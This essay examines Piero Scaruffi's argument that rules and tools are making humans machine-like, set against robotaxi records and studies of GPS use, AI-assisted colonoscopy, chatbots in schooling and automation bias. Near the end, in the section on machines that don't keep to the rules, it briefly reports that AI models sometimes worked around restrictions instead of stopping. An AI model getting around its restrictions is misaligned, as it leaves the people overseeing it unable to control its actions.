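# Piero Scaruffi's argument that humans becoming machine-like is the real risk

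## Scaruffi's claim and the book it comes from

Piero Scaruffi (born 1955) is an Italian-American historian of technology and culture. He earned a degree in mathematics at the University of Turin and worked for some years on artificial intelligence at Olivetti, the Italian maker of office machines and computers. In *Intelligence is not Artificial* (2018), he writes that his greatest worry about the age of smart machines is "a possible decrease in human intelligence". Superintelligence, a machine that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, seems remote to him. He believes people are already giving up the habit of thinking, because rules, routines and simple devices give them few occasions to think.

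Many of the book's premises concern what machines could do when Scaruffi wrote it, so the dates of the text matter. He began the book in September 2013, and the first edition came out that year as *Demystifying Machine Intelligence*. He finished the revised edition, *Intelligence is not Artificial* (2016), in June 2016, the year Google's AlphaGo program beat the Go master Lee Sedol. A much longer version followed in April 2018, though one of his own web pages calls it the 2019 edition. His list of editions also includes Chinese editions from 2017 and 2020, but no newer English one. The chapters on his website have a 2018 copyright line and differ in places from the 2016 wording.

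### What he was answering

The Singularity is the hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence and improve themselves beyond human understanding or control. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and a critic of his own industry, retells a version that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used to tell over dinner in the early 1980s. Lanier's account appears in *An Apocalypse of Self-Abdication*, an excerpt from his book *You Are Not a Gadget* on the website of the bookseller Powell's. In Minsky's story, robots learn to build copies of themselves, each slightly better than its maker. Better robots also build faster, so each generation arrives sooner than the last. People may go on thinking they are in charge until superintelligent robots rule the Earth.

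Scaruffi credits the inventor Ray Kurzweil with making the idea popular, and he regards it as religion in reverse. Its believers expect human intelligence to create a mind beyond human understanding, whereas religious believers held that such a mind had created human intelligence. Some of them expect immortality and the rest expect extinction. The comparison may well explain the idea's appeal, but it has no bearing on whether a machine could improve itself, and Scaruffi does not rule that out. He thinks artificial general intelligence (a machine with human-level ability in all areas) is possible but needs "a major revolution in the field".

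By the time Scaruffi revised the book, some famous people had joined the pessimists. In 2014 and 2015, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates publicly warned that AI endangered humankind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had just published *Superintelligence*, which added to the same discussion. They feared what is now called existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The first edition of Scaruffi's book predates these warnings, but the 2016 edition has a chapter, "Why I am not Afraid of A.I.", that opens with them.

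In his preface he gives five reasons for not being afraid:

1. Most of AI's achievements are not that impressive when one looks closely.
2. Most of the intelligence that machines display is due to the structured environment people build for them, his term for surroundings and procedures so regular that acting in them takes little thought.
3. Progress has accelerated in other eras too.
4. Superhuman, or at least non-human, intelligence has always been around. Countless animals outdo people at something, and the clock, an invention almost a thousand years old, counts the hours, minutes and seconds between two events as no human can.
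5. He is "more concerned about the future of human intelligence" than about what becomes of the machines' kind.

The claim about people is the last of Scaruffi's five reasons and fits oddly with the others. The first three are about how far machines have come and how fast they are advancing. The first has aged worst, because it is a verdict on the machines of 2016, when he could call real progress since the field's founding "negligible". The fourth uses the word "superhuman" so broadly that it includes clocks, which doesn't weaken warnings about machines that could design better machines. The fifth only ranks two worries, and both could be justified, but it doesn't depend on the first four. People could be losing their judgement whether or not machines are advancing, so the claim needs its own evidence.

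### Two ways to pass the Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed his test of machine intelligence in 1950. In the usual version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, both out of sight, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Scaruffi observes that the result depends on the difference between the two, which can shrink because machines become more intelligent or because humans become less so. He writes that one may equally ask, "when can we say that humans have become as stupid as a machine?" He calls the moment when the two are level the Turing Point.

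He then describes three stages of civilisation. In the first, stupid machines live alongside intelligent humans; in the second, both are intelligent; in the third, intelligent machines live alongside stupid humans. He illustrates both changes with the task of crossing a street. He guesses that it will probably take several decades to build a robot that can cross without help from a traffic light, while the day when the average person can no longer do so "is coming much sooner". He offers no figures for either guess. His evidence that human intelligence is "imploding" also comes from everyday life. He suggests asking your grandparents what they could do, and lists skills from multiplication to mending a broken shoe. He also mentions speakers at events he runs in the San Francisco Bay Area who cannot give their talk when the laptop won't connect to the projector. These examples are recognisable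 but one-sided, since he concedes in the same chapter that people gained a skill as well as losing one with each invention, yet counts only the losses.

The claim that humans could sink to the level of machines also assumes that both can be measured on the same scale. Elsewhere in the 2016 edition, Scaruffi denies this. He argues that machines are neither intelligent nor stupid, because people coined those words for human behaviour, and that "machine intelligence" makes as much sense as "human furniture". If he is right, there is no shared scale on which to place the Turing Point. A weaker version of the idea survives, in which an observer may be unable to tell a person's behaviour from a machine's in a particular task. That would still be worth knowing, but it would not support the conclusion he wants to draw about the human species as a whole.

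### Three routes to "dumber" humans

How would people sink? Scaruffi names three routes, all connected with technology, though in different ways.

Scaruffi first argues that when a new technology makes a skill unnecessary, people may lose it within a generation. This is usually called deskilling, the loss of an ability because a tool or procedure has removed the need to practise it. His examples include arithmetic after the pocket calculator and the sense of direction after phone navigation. He also acknowledges the benefits, reporting that computers and email turned him into a "highly-productive multi-tasking cyborg" but ruined his letters to friends and had similar effects on his poetry.

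Scaruffi argues that rules are the second way people become machine-like. Society introduces regulations to make people safer and more efficient, but people who follow them think less and less, until they behave like unintelligent machines. They lose common sense, the ordinary judgement needed in situations no rule covers. He describes the government officials and company employees he deals with as "trained like monkeys" to repeat a prescribed routine. In the preface, he says that the attempt to turn machines into humans has not got very far, while the attempt to turn humans into machines through endless rules is going very well.

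The third route is through attention, because overworked people hear only the short version of anything. Scaruffi complains of the "elevator pitch", of meetings that may not exceed thirty minutes, and of readers who stop after the first lines of an email. He says there are issues nobody can fully understand in twenty minutes, and that a scientist who is right but speaks badly will lose a twenty-minute argument. In October 2014, Musk told an MIT conference that he feared machines would start building smarter machines. Scaruffi jokes in reply that he fears attention spans will soon be too short for anyone to explain the consequences of a short attention span. But he seriously thinks the human race may "self-destruct" because the people who make its decisions cannot follow an issue to the end. This is the only one of the three routes for which he explains how a decline in thinking might become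 a catastrophe, but it also has the least evidence, since he cites no measurements of attention.

### The postscript, and a tension

Scaruffi closes the book with a list of things he did not say. The list includes "I did not write that technology makes you stupid." He says he wrote that rules and regulations make people stupid, and that technology serves to "establish, enforce and multiply" those rules.

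In the earlier chapter, Scaruffi says that technology as such is not to blame, although some paragraphs before that he seems to blame it. He writes there, "Every tool deprives humans of the training they need to maintain a skill," and remarks that technology is, in a sense, about giving dumb people the tools to become dumber and still live happily. On his account, somebody first simplifies and standardises a process, such as serving fast food or answering a question about a bank balance. The job then takes much less skill, so replacing the worker with a machine is easy and natural. The machine is therefore "often an effect, not a cause". Once it is there, it holds people to the rules and makes it possible to add more.

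Both passages appear in the 2016 edition, so Scaruffi didn't add the postscript later to soften his claim. He seems to have noticed the tension between them, though, because the web version of the chapter adds that illiterate people have better memories than literate people, and that this doesn't make the literate dumber. The argument is sensible, but it weakens his case. If losing a skill is not the same as losing intelligence, then the grandparents who could multiply and mend shoes are no longer evidence that human intelligence is imploding. If it is the same, then tools do make people stupid and the postscript is wrong. He could resolve this by saying that some skills matter more than others. He starts to do so when he suggests that a person who never learns to find the way may miss other kinds of thought too, but he doesn't develop the idea.

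Someone who blames tools will want people to keep practising what the tools do for them, while someone who blames rules will focus on employers, agencies and legislators and expect little from slowing down AI. Scaruffi leaned further towards blaming rules as the book grew. Another paragraph missing from the 2016 text describes automation as part of the "Spartanization" of societies, in which all regimes, for efficiency, want people to act as machines that follow standard processes. In his summary of the expanded edition, Scaruffi says his real worry is the "vast algorithmic bureaucracies" that people are creating everywhere, "with or without machines".

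Scaruffi says several times that he wants intelligent machines, and he fears they "will not come soon enough". He argues that rich countries are ageing and will not have enough young people to care for the old, and that somebody has to clear landmines and clean up after the nuclear accident at Fukushima. He adds that if the world abolishes poverty in the next fifty years, nobody will be willing to collect the garbage. He dislikes stupid machines, which work only if people come down to their level, as when a caller must press digits on a phone to request a service. Still, his hopes for intelligent machines are in some tension with his first route. One robot he hopes for would walk a lost visitor to the right place, and he criticizes the phone for providing that kind of help.

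### Lanier, and Frischmann and Selinger

Lanier, like Scaruffi, applied the Turing Test to people. His essay *Agents of Alienation*, from the days of Microsoft's Bob and Apple's Newton, attacked "intelligent agents", programs that would get to know their users and pick out their news for them. In his account, a user first defers to the program because its makers call it smart, then begins to treat it as a person, then begins to think of himself as something like a computer, and finally keeps to the categories the software happens to have. "You make yourself dumb," Lanier writes, so that the agent will look clever. He made the same charge in *You Are Not a Gadget*, where, as The Fortnightly Review (2010) quotes him, people "degrade themselves in order to make machines seem smart all the time". In Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he gave the financial example of Americans who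 dealt foolishly with deeply flawed credit and mortgage algorithms.

Lanier concludes from this that when a machine passes Turing's test, nobody can tell whether the computer got smarter or the human got stupider, because the human is the most flexible part of the experiment. Scaruffi makes a similar point about a different participant in Turing's three-party game. Lanier is mostly talking about the judge, who lowers the bar, while Scaruffi is talking about the human contestant, who gets worse. A lenient judge can recover by expecting more, and Lanier thinks the same software does no such damage to a user who treats it as a tool and takes responsibility for editing what it does. Scaruffi's clerk has neither option, because an employer wrote the routine. Scaruffi's 2016 reading list includes a piece by Lanier on the Singularity as a religion, but he names no source for the two-way reading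 in his chapter on the Turing Point.

In April 2018, the same month as Scaruffi's expanded edition, the law professor Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger published *Re-Engineering Humanity*, a book-length version of the worry. Frischmann and Selinger (2018) study how data-driven technology may be making people behave like "simple machines", which their publisher presents as a more immediate dilemma than AI rebelling against us. One of their examples is clicking to accept an app's legal terms, which designers have made so easy that users learn not to read what they agree to. Frischmann told UnHerd, a British magazine, that he doesn't really care about the engineering of intelligent machines and is "more concerned about the engineering of unintelligent humans", almost the same words as Scaruffi's fifth reason.

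Frischmann and Selinger differ from Scaruffi on what being machine-like means. Scaruffi treats it as another name for stupidity. Frischmann told Quartz that people in surroundings engineered to keep them always perfectly rational would also be behaving like machines, in a way that ought to worry us. Frischmann and Selinger also try to make the claim testable. Frischmann's earlier paper *Human-focused Turing tests* (September 2014) proposed four tests for telling humans from machines: mathematical computation, random number generation, common sense and rationality. The book uses a two-step procedure, which Frischmann and Selinger set out again in *Is Technology Re-Engineering Humanity?* (2019). The first step is to find out, by a real experiment or a thought experiment, whether people in a particular context are behaving like simple machines. The second step, taken only if they are, is to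 look more closely at what the technology is doing to them and whether it is bad. A thought experiment is weak evidence, but it is right to check the behavior before judging the technology, and the check can show that people in a given context are not behaving like simple machines. Scaruffi's chapter on the Turing Point has no such check, and he generalizes almost directly from the official reciting a script to the human race.

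## How simplified surroundings let simple machines replace people

Scaruffi's worry about people rests on his view that machines take over human work mostly because people have already simplified the work and the places where they do it. In *Intermezzo* (2018), a very short chapter, he writes that machines "are not becoming particularly more intelligent" and that people are regulating their own behaviour until machines can replace them. His claim about how jobs get automated has held up much better than his claim about how little machines can do unaided.

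### From common sense to the cheaper worker

Scaruffi's argument starts from the difficulty of programming common sense, a problem that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, lectured on in 1958. Scaruffi illustrates it with a request to cook dinner from whatever high-protein food is in the kitchen cabinet. People understand without being told that this excludes the spider on the cabinet wall and the toddler hiding inside, but a machine needs a list of exclusions, and that list has no obvious end. In *Dystopian Quartet 1. Andante* (2018), he adds that it is easier to describe mathematically how a master plays chess than how a waiter cleans a table.

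Removing the need for common sense proved easier than programming it, and Scaruffi thinks societies have been removing that need for most of their history. His example is catching a bus. In some poor countries a traveller doesn't know when the bus will come, what it will cost or what it will look like, and has to hope the driver remembers where to stop. In a rich country the bus shows its destination, stops only at official stops and displays each stop's name on a screen. A robot could use the rich country's bus far more easily. So could a distracted passenger, because the passenger gets home through what Scaruffi calls "you plus the structured environment" in *Intelligent Behavior in Structured Environments* (2018).

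Once people work by fixed steps that a machine can also perform, the employer chooses between them on cost. Scaruffi's example is a sandwich chain that standardised its process so that it could hire unskilled teenagers instead of experienced chefs. He thought robots were already clever enough to make the sandwiches and that the teenagers kept their jobs only because they were cheaper. The chain was trying to save money, not to build intelligence. Scaruffi thought organisations introduced most of the rules that suit machines for the same reason, and that buying the machine was simply the next way to save.

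That sounds right for sandwich chains, but he offers no history to support the "most", and one of his own stories suggests that some rules exist to prevent theft. At the border between Haiti and the Dominican Republic, he had to guess which money changers were honest, haggle over the rate and guard his wallet from pickpockets. At a Western airport, he had to show a passport, a boarding pass and earlier receipts to change three dollars, which he calls "silly beyond belief". The procedure is silly, but he didn't have to deal with pickpockets there.

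### A paediatrician's visits

Scaruffi insists that first "we dehumanize the job" and only then a machine does what is left of it. His best example comes from a friend, Steve Kaufman, a lifelong paediatrician.

Computers could do little in medicine while doctors kept their notes on paper, in handwriting that other people could hardly read. Databases made the records usable by computers, but doctors then had to enter data for each visit, so they spent more of it typing, sometimes without looking the patient in the eye. Kaufman realised that a nurse practitioner could fill in the same forms and click the same buttons, so the job needed less and less of what he knew. Scaruffi expects that once only the forms remain, it will be relatively easy to have software complete them.

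He grants that patients benefit from a shorter average hospital stay, but they lose the bond with a doctor who knows them. Kaufman gives the example of an asthmatic patient who is also suicidal. A doctor who knows the patient may notice the suicide risk, but one who doesn't will cure the asthma and miss it. The machine will then record the case as a success even though the patient died by suicide.

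This is one doctor's account, with no figures for the gain or the loss, and legible records help human doctors too. It is still the strongest passage in the chapter, because it shows an easy mistake to make about automation. A program that matches paediatricians at everything on the form may still be unable to do a paediatrician's job, because the form had already left out part of that job. A fair test would compare the program with what Kaufman did before the forms arrived.

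Telephone menus similarly require customers to translate their problem into digits instead of just explaining it. That translation is the difficult part, and once the caller has done it, the machine only has to recognise the digits.

### Robotaxis without rails

Scaruffi applied the theory to self-driving cars. He wrote that anyone who says a computer is driving the car is "distorting the facts", because marked lanes and detailed maps guide the car much as rails guide a locomotive. He thought such cars could use ordinary streets only after the roads were refitted with devices to direct the car at every point. He also thought they would cope with Lagos or Tehran only when traffic there became as orderly as California's.

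He was wrong about the refitting, since Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers through ordinary streets without a driver. It operates in 15 American cities, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. In October it opened its service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state regulator data to put its California rides at about 357,000 a week in September. Robotaxis are also booming in China, and companies are starting trials in several European capitals, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026).

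Waymo's cars also crash less often than human drivers. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's own comparison gives 82% fewer injury-causing crashes, as reported in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The company's advantage is larger still for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, as Loupia (2026) notes in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. These results are hard to reconcile with the comparison to a locomotive, since pedestrians and cyclists are the part of traffic least like a railway. Human drivers also have the same lanes, lights and signs, so the road can't explain why they crash more often.

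Waymo does supply some structure of its own. It maps an area in detail before opening service there, and Scaruffi counted maps among the things that really drive the car, though a map doesn't change the street itself. The company also employs people to help when the software has difficulty. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of them are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet that had 3,000 cars in February. They answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and the software can use or reject their advice. Only a team based in the United States could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

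Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, thinks Waymo is playing down the role of its remote staff. He argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that the car and its assistant need to be acceptably safe together. The practice extends well beyond Waymo. Senator Markey's office wrote to seven American operators about their remote staff, who advise cars in difficult or confusing situations. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote help in California between July and September, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a person who drove 10,000 miles a year would phone somebody for help 49 times a year. Seventy people can't be steering thousands of cars, so "remote drivers" overstates their role. But they make judgements the car can't, and Koopman is right that the safety record reflects the work of both.

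The failures of self-driving cars fit Scaruffi's theory better than their successes do. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from state freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes three cars entering an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 and, the next day, a car trying to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zones and the cars hit nothing. It also stopped using freeways elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas.

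Days later Waymo issued a recall, through a software update, because its cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes being baffled on first seeing a California patrol car zigzag across every lane with its lights on, but slowing down anyway out of common sense. Waymo's cars keep running into situations they have "no script to handle", according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

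Scaruffi had presented the highway, with its clearly marked lanes and exits, as the easy case for self-driving cars. But the cars had trouble there when cones or a police officer overrode the markings, while they kept working on city streets. Structure matters, but a road that is orderly for months can still require common sense for a few minutes.

The web version of his chapter adds a distinction that the 2016 edition lacks. A "driver-less" vehicle works because designers have removed everything extraordinary from its surroundings, whereas a "self-driving" one can make decisions in extraordinary circumstances, "anytime, anywhere". Waymo's cars are somewhere in between, because they face many extraordinary circumstances that nobody has removed and sometimes handle them wrongly. But "anywhere" is a demanding standard even for people, since Scaruffi himself says that Western tourists in Iran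 spend hours working out how to cross a boulevard. Waymo's record in America doesn't settle his claim about Lagos and Tehran. Chinese developers, at least, have sought out disorderly traffic by taking their technology to the roundabout at the Arc de Triomphe in Paris, as described in The Star's *Chinese auto-driving tech takes on Europe's wildest roundabout* (2026).

### Requests that fit no menu

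The telephone menu example is more outdated than the remarks about cars. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, accept requests however people phrase them, including requests that are rambling, misspelt or half explained. Software agents built on these models can carry out such requests over many steps, using a web browser or a code editor as a person would.

In 2016 Scaruffi proposed a simple test to tell machines from people. If the doll will not fit in the box because it is too big, which of the two is too big? He said people would get such questions right almost every time, while machines would guess and be right only half the time. Language models now answer them easily. He also expected engineers to write a separate program for each of millions of everyday situations, but one model now handles requests that no engineer foresaw.

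Scaruffi's premise that progress in AI had been negligible is now out of date. He had partly abandoned it by 2018, when he wrote that the AI scientists of the 1950s, long mocked for their predictions, had turned out to be "mostly right", because neural networks on powerful chips could perform many intelligent tasks. He made an exception for common sense. Machines have much more of it now, though the car that tried to pass the highway patrol suggests that they still lack some.

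Scaruffi wrote that "we do not automate jobs as they are", and he was right about machines that could only follow fixed steps, because an employer had to simplify the work first. Taxi driving partly followed that sequence, since ride-hailing apps were setting fares and choosing routes before robotaxis arrived. But a machine that understands ordinary requests can do some untidy work without that simplification, so his sequence is no longer the only way to automate a job. Scaruffi also believed that the less structured a job's surroundings, the less likely a machine was to replace the person doing it. Workers can rely on that less than they could in 2016, so his theory was too optimistic on this point.

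### Work that a computer can check

A narrower version of his claim about machines holds up well. AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the results automatically, partly because developers can set a model a problem, let it try many times, have a program mark every attempt, and adjust the model towards whatever succeeded. Mathematical proof suits this method because mathematicians can write proofs in a language, such as Lean, in which a computer verifies each step. In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades, some of them in that form. Software suits it too, because automated tests quickly show whether a program does what it should. Programmers had been writing such tests for years to catch their own mistakes, so they had structured their environment, in Scaruffi's sense, well before AI agents arrived.

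This structure differs from his, though. Rails guide a locomotive to its destination, while a proof checker only confirms that a proof is correct. The machine still has to find the proof, and when no human has found it before, the environment can't explain the machine's success. The checker does help explain why machines progressed sooner in mathematics than in Kaufman's consulting room. A model trained on records that counted the asthmatic patient as a success would learn to produce more outcomes of that sort.

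Some workplaces are changing to suit the machines. Programmers now keep instruction files in their projects for agents to read. According to an August 2026 headline in The Star, Malaysia was preparing road networks and laws for autonomous vehicles. That is a little closer to what Scaruffi predicted, though preparing a road needn't mean putting guiding devices in it. These examples are scattered, and there are counterexamples. Agents can use websites designed for people, and robotaxis use streets built for human drivers. Machines have adapted a good deal to their surroundings, although Scaruffi expected nearly all the change to be in the surroundings.

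### Machines that don't keep to the rules

In *Intermezzo*, Scaruffi says that structuring an environment removes the disorder of both nature and people. He saw that this would have an odd consequence if machines became truly intelligent. If an intelligent machine resembles people as they were before society taught them to obey rules, it may also have their "unpredictable, chaotic, anarchic behavior", which the rules exist to suppress. People who had disciplined themselves to behave like machines would then have made machines as disorderly as humans used to be.

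Scaruffi presents this as an irony, not a prediction. The "if" matters because a machine could be very capable without having the temperament of a living thing. A capable machine may still disobey, though. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping. This is quite different from the quirkiness Scaruffi had in mind, because a model can get around a rule simply by pursuing its task too single-mindedly. But either kind of unruliness would undermine the employer's reason for buying the machine, which on Scaruffi's account was that it cost less than a person and would follow the steps. If it doesn't follow them, the employer has to pay someone to watch it.

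## Whether rules and machines are weakening human judgement

Anyone supervising a machine must know the work well enough to notice a mistake, be willing to doubt the machine, and have the authority to stop it. Scaruffi thinks people are losing all three, though he tends not to distinguish them. He says that tools erode skills, that people believe machines too readily, and that machines built to enforce rules leave no room for common sense. He argues almost entirely from anecdote. Researchers have studied skills and trust, while the best evidence about rule-enforcing systems comes from official inquiries.

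### Finding the way

Scaruffi's most developed example of a lost skill is navigation. In *What is the Opposite of the Singularity?*, Scaruffi (2018) argues that people who always follow a phone's directions never explore, so their brains get no practice in making cognitive maps, an idea the psychologist Edward Tolman introduced in 1948 to explain how higher animals orient themselves. Scaruffi adds that if the linguist George Lakoff is right that all thinking grows out of physical metaphors, countless thoughts can occur only to brains that can handle cognitive maps. Without such maps, he argues, people might be unable to read novels or discover scientific theories.

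The research on satellite navigation only concerns the first step, from following directions to having poorer mental maps. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, studied 50 regular drivers in Montreal aged 19 to 35. They estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use, then had them find objects in virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks, without navigation aids. Drivers with more GPS hours noticed fewer landmarks (a correlation of −0.26) and drew worse maps of the maze (−0.22). Both correlations are small, and GPS hours accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the maps.

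Three years later 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used GPS most in the meantime had got worse at drawing the map, and the correlation was much larger this time (−0.52). Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that GPS caused the decline, because heavy users hadn't rated their sense of direction any lower than light users had. But in the maze where the drivers drew maps, those ratings had no significant relation to any measure of performance, so some people may navigate badly without knowing it and use GPS more for that reason.

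A much larger study found no link. In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (2024), Yavuz, He and colleagues gave 817 Americans nearly the same questionnaire about GPS reliance, then tested them on a phone game in which they studied a map and steered a boat to a series of targets. GPS reliance had no significant association with how directly they reached the targets, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a small one. People who spent more hours playing video games navigated better, though the test was itself a video game.

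Miola, Muffato and colleagues, in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and pooled results from 18. They found small negative correlations between GPS use and both knowledge of one's surroundings (−0.18) and self-rated sense of direction (−0.25). The estimated correlation with wayfinding was slightly positive, but too uncertain to rule out a sizeable correlation in either direction. They rated 69% of the studies as having a moderate to high risk of bias.

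The results on knowledge of surroundings also depend on the study method. All five studies that asked people about their own GPS use found that heavier users knew less about their surroundings. Six experiments gave some participants GPS and others a different aid or none. Two found that the GPS group learned less about the place, two found that it learned more, and two found no difference. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if poor navigators choose GPS, although an experiment on a single route can't show the effects of years of use.

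So Scaruffi may be right about cognitive maps, but there is little evidence of lasting harm, and these studies don't support extending his argument to novels and scientific theories. Dahmani and Bohbot also tested their drivers' memory and non-verbal intelligence. The scores of the 13 who returned had not changed. A sample of 13 young adults is too small to settle much, but these tests are the closest any of the studies comes to measuring the general decline that Scaruffi fears.

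### Doctors after AI

Losing skill is more serious for a doctor, who may miss a cancer, than for a driver, who may get lost for a few minutes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, of colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen to help the doctor find them.

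Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The software was then on some days and off on others, so the same 19 doctors, who had nearly 28 years' experience on average, worked both with and without it. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, on days when the software was off, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648).

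A fall of six percentage points is large, and it remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations nearly doubled.

Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had any help. Either their skills had declined too much for the software to make up the difference, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the pace of work. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

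Three months also seems too short to lose a skill practised for 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people looked around the image less when AI was helping. If that explains the Polish result, the doctors had stopped looking as carefully and could presumably start again.

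A Norwegian trial fits this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
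| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

*Share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, from Pedersen and colleagues.*

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect there may have been stronger and may wear off. Their own trial could have missed a modest loss, because three of the seven inexperienced doctors did no more than 25 examinations in the last phase.

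### Pupils with a chatbot

The colonoscopists had learned their skill long before they started using the software. Scaruffi also worries about people who never learn a skill, and there is better evidence for that worry.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in high-school mathematics. The trial took place in Turkey in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute sessions, one group practised with only their textbooks and notes, a second had a program that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a version with added instructions meant to protect learning.

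The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that the ordinary chatbot improved pupils' results in practice by 48% and the modified one by 127%. After the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had one, while the modified version largely avoided this harm. Bastani and colleagues say pupils had been using the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

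The trial was randomised, so it is much harder to argue that weaker pupils had chosen the chatbot. It is the strongest evidence here for Scaruffi's claim about skills, but it covered only a few mathematics lessons and measured marks, not intelligence. It also counts against his remark that every tool deprives people of the training they need, since two versions of the same tool had very different effects. Chatbots are far better at mathematics now than in 2023, which probably makes it more tempting to let them do the exercise.

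### What people get in return

Scaruffi partly accepts the usual reply that handing over a task frees people to learn something else. He says that writing weakened people's memories but let them store far more knowledge and spread it faster. However, he argues that weaker memories also led people to invent more tools, each of which made them lose another skill, and he calls it debatable whether writing was worth all these losses.

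None of the studies above measured what people did with the effort they saved, so they can't show whether people were better off using the tool. A test taken without the tool measures only the loss of skill. Some people have little skill to lose because they weren't good at the task to begin with. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports that drivers who use GPS for the whole of a journey to a new place rate their sense of direction lower than those who keep it as a backup. If GPS gets them to places they would otherwise avoid, they may well be better off with it.

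The reply is weaker when a person is supposed to check the machine, because the checker needs the skill that the machine has made unnecessary and must be willing to use it.

### Believing the machine

Scaruffi writes that he is less afraid of machine intelligence than of "human gullibility". When his hiking group drives to the mountains, some of his friends insist on using the navigator even when someone in the car knows the route very well. They stop the car if the navigator stops working, and they defend it even after it has taken them to the wrong place. He adds that if he gives bad directions once, he loses credibility for a long time, whereas people treat a navigator's mistake as an occasional glitch.

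Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggested answer that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to just under half.

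The radiologists were specialists looking at the evidence itself, so the result is more worrying than the case of hikers who follow a navigator. However, the experimenters made the system wrong far more often than a hospital would accept, and the study provides little evidence of how often such errors happen in practice. Experience gave the radiologists some protection, which suggests that loss of skill and excessive trust could make each other worse.

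Scaruffi's claim that people forgive machines more easily than they forgive each other is doubtful as a general rule. In the Norwegian trial the software did not help the experienced doctors, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. Some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing, and its false alarms could be exhausting. People can also trust a machine too little, and a doctor who ignores a good one may miss a cancer.

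### A cold room

In *The Dangers of Machine Intelligence*, Scaruffi (2018) gives an example of machines that enforce rules. At a prestigious university in the San Francisco Bay Area, where summer evenings are chilly, computers run the air conditioning for as long as people are in the building, however cold it gets outside. Audiences at evening events bring sweaters and even winter coats. Scaruffi tried different offices for months before he was told that "apparently it is very difficult to reset the building's thermostat".

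Scaruffi says that machines like the thermostat exist to overcome people's common sense, and that they stop us from acting sensibly "precisely because they work perfectly well". But everyone in his story knows the room is too cold and has the sense to bring a coat. They just can't get at the controls, so the story doesn't show people becoming stupid. Perhaps people who can never act on their judgement eventually stop using it, but that is a separate claim, which the story doesn't support.

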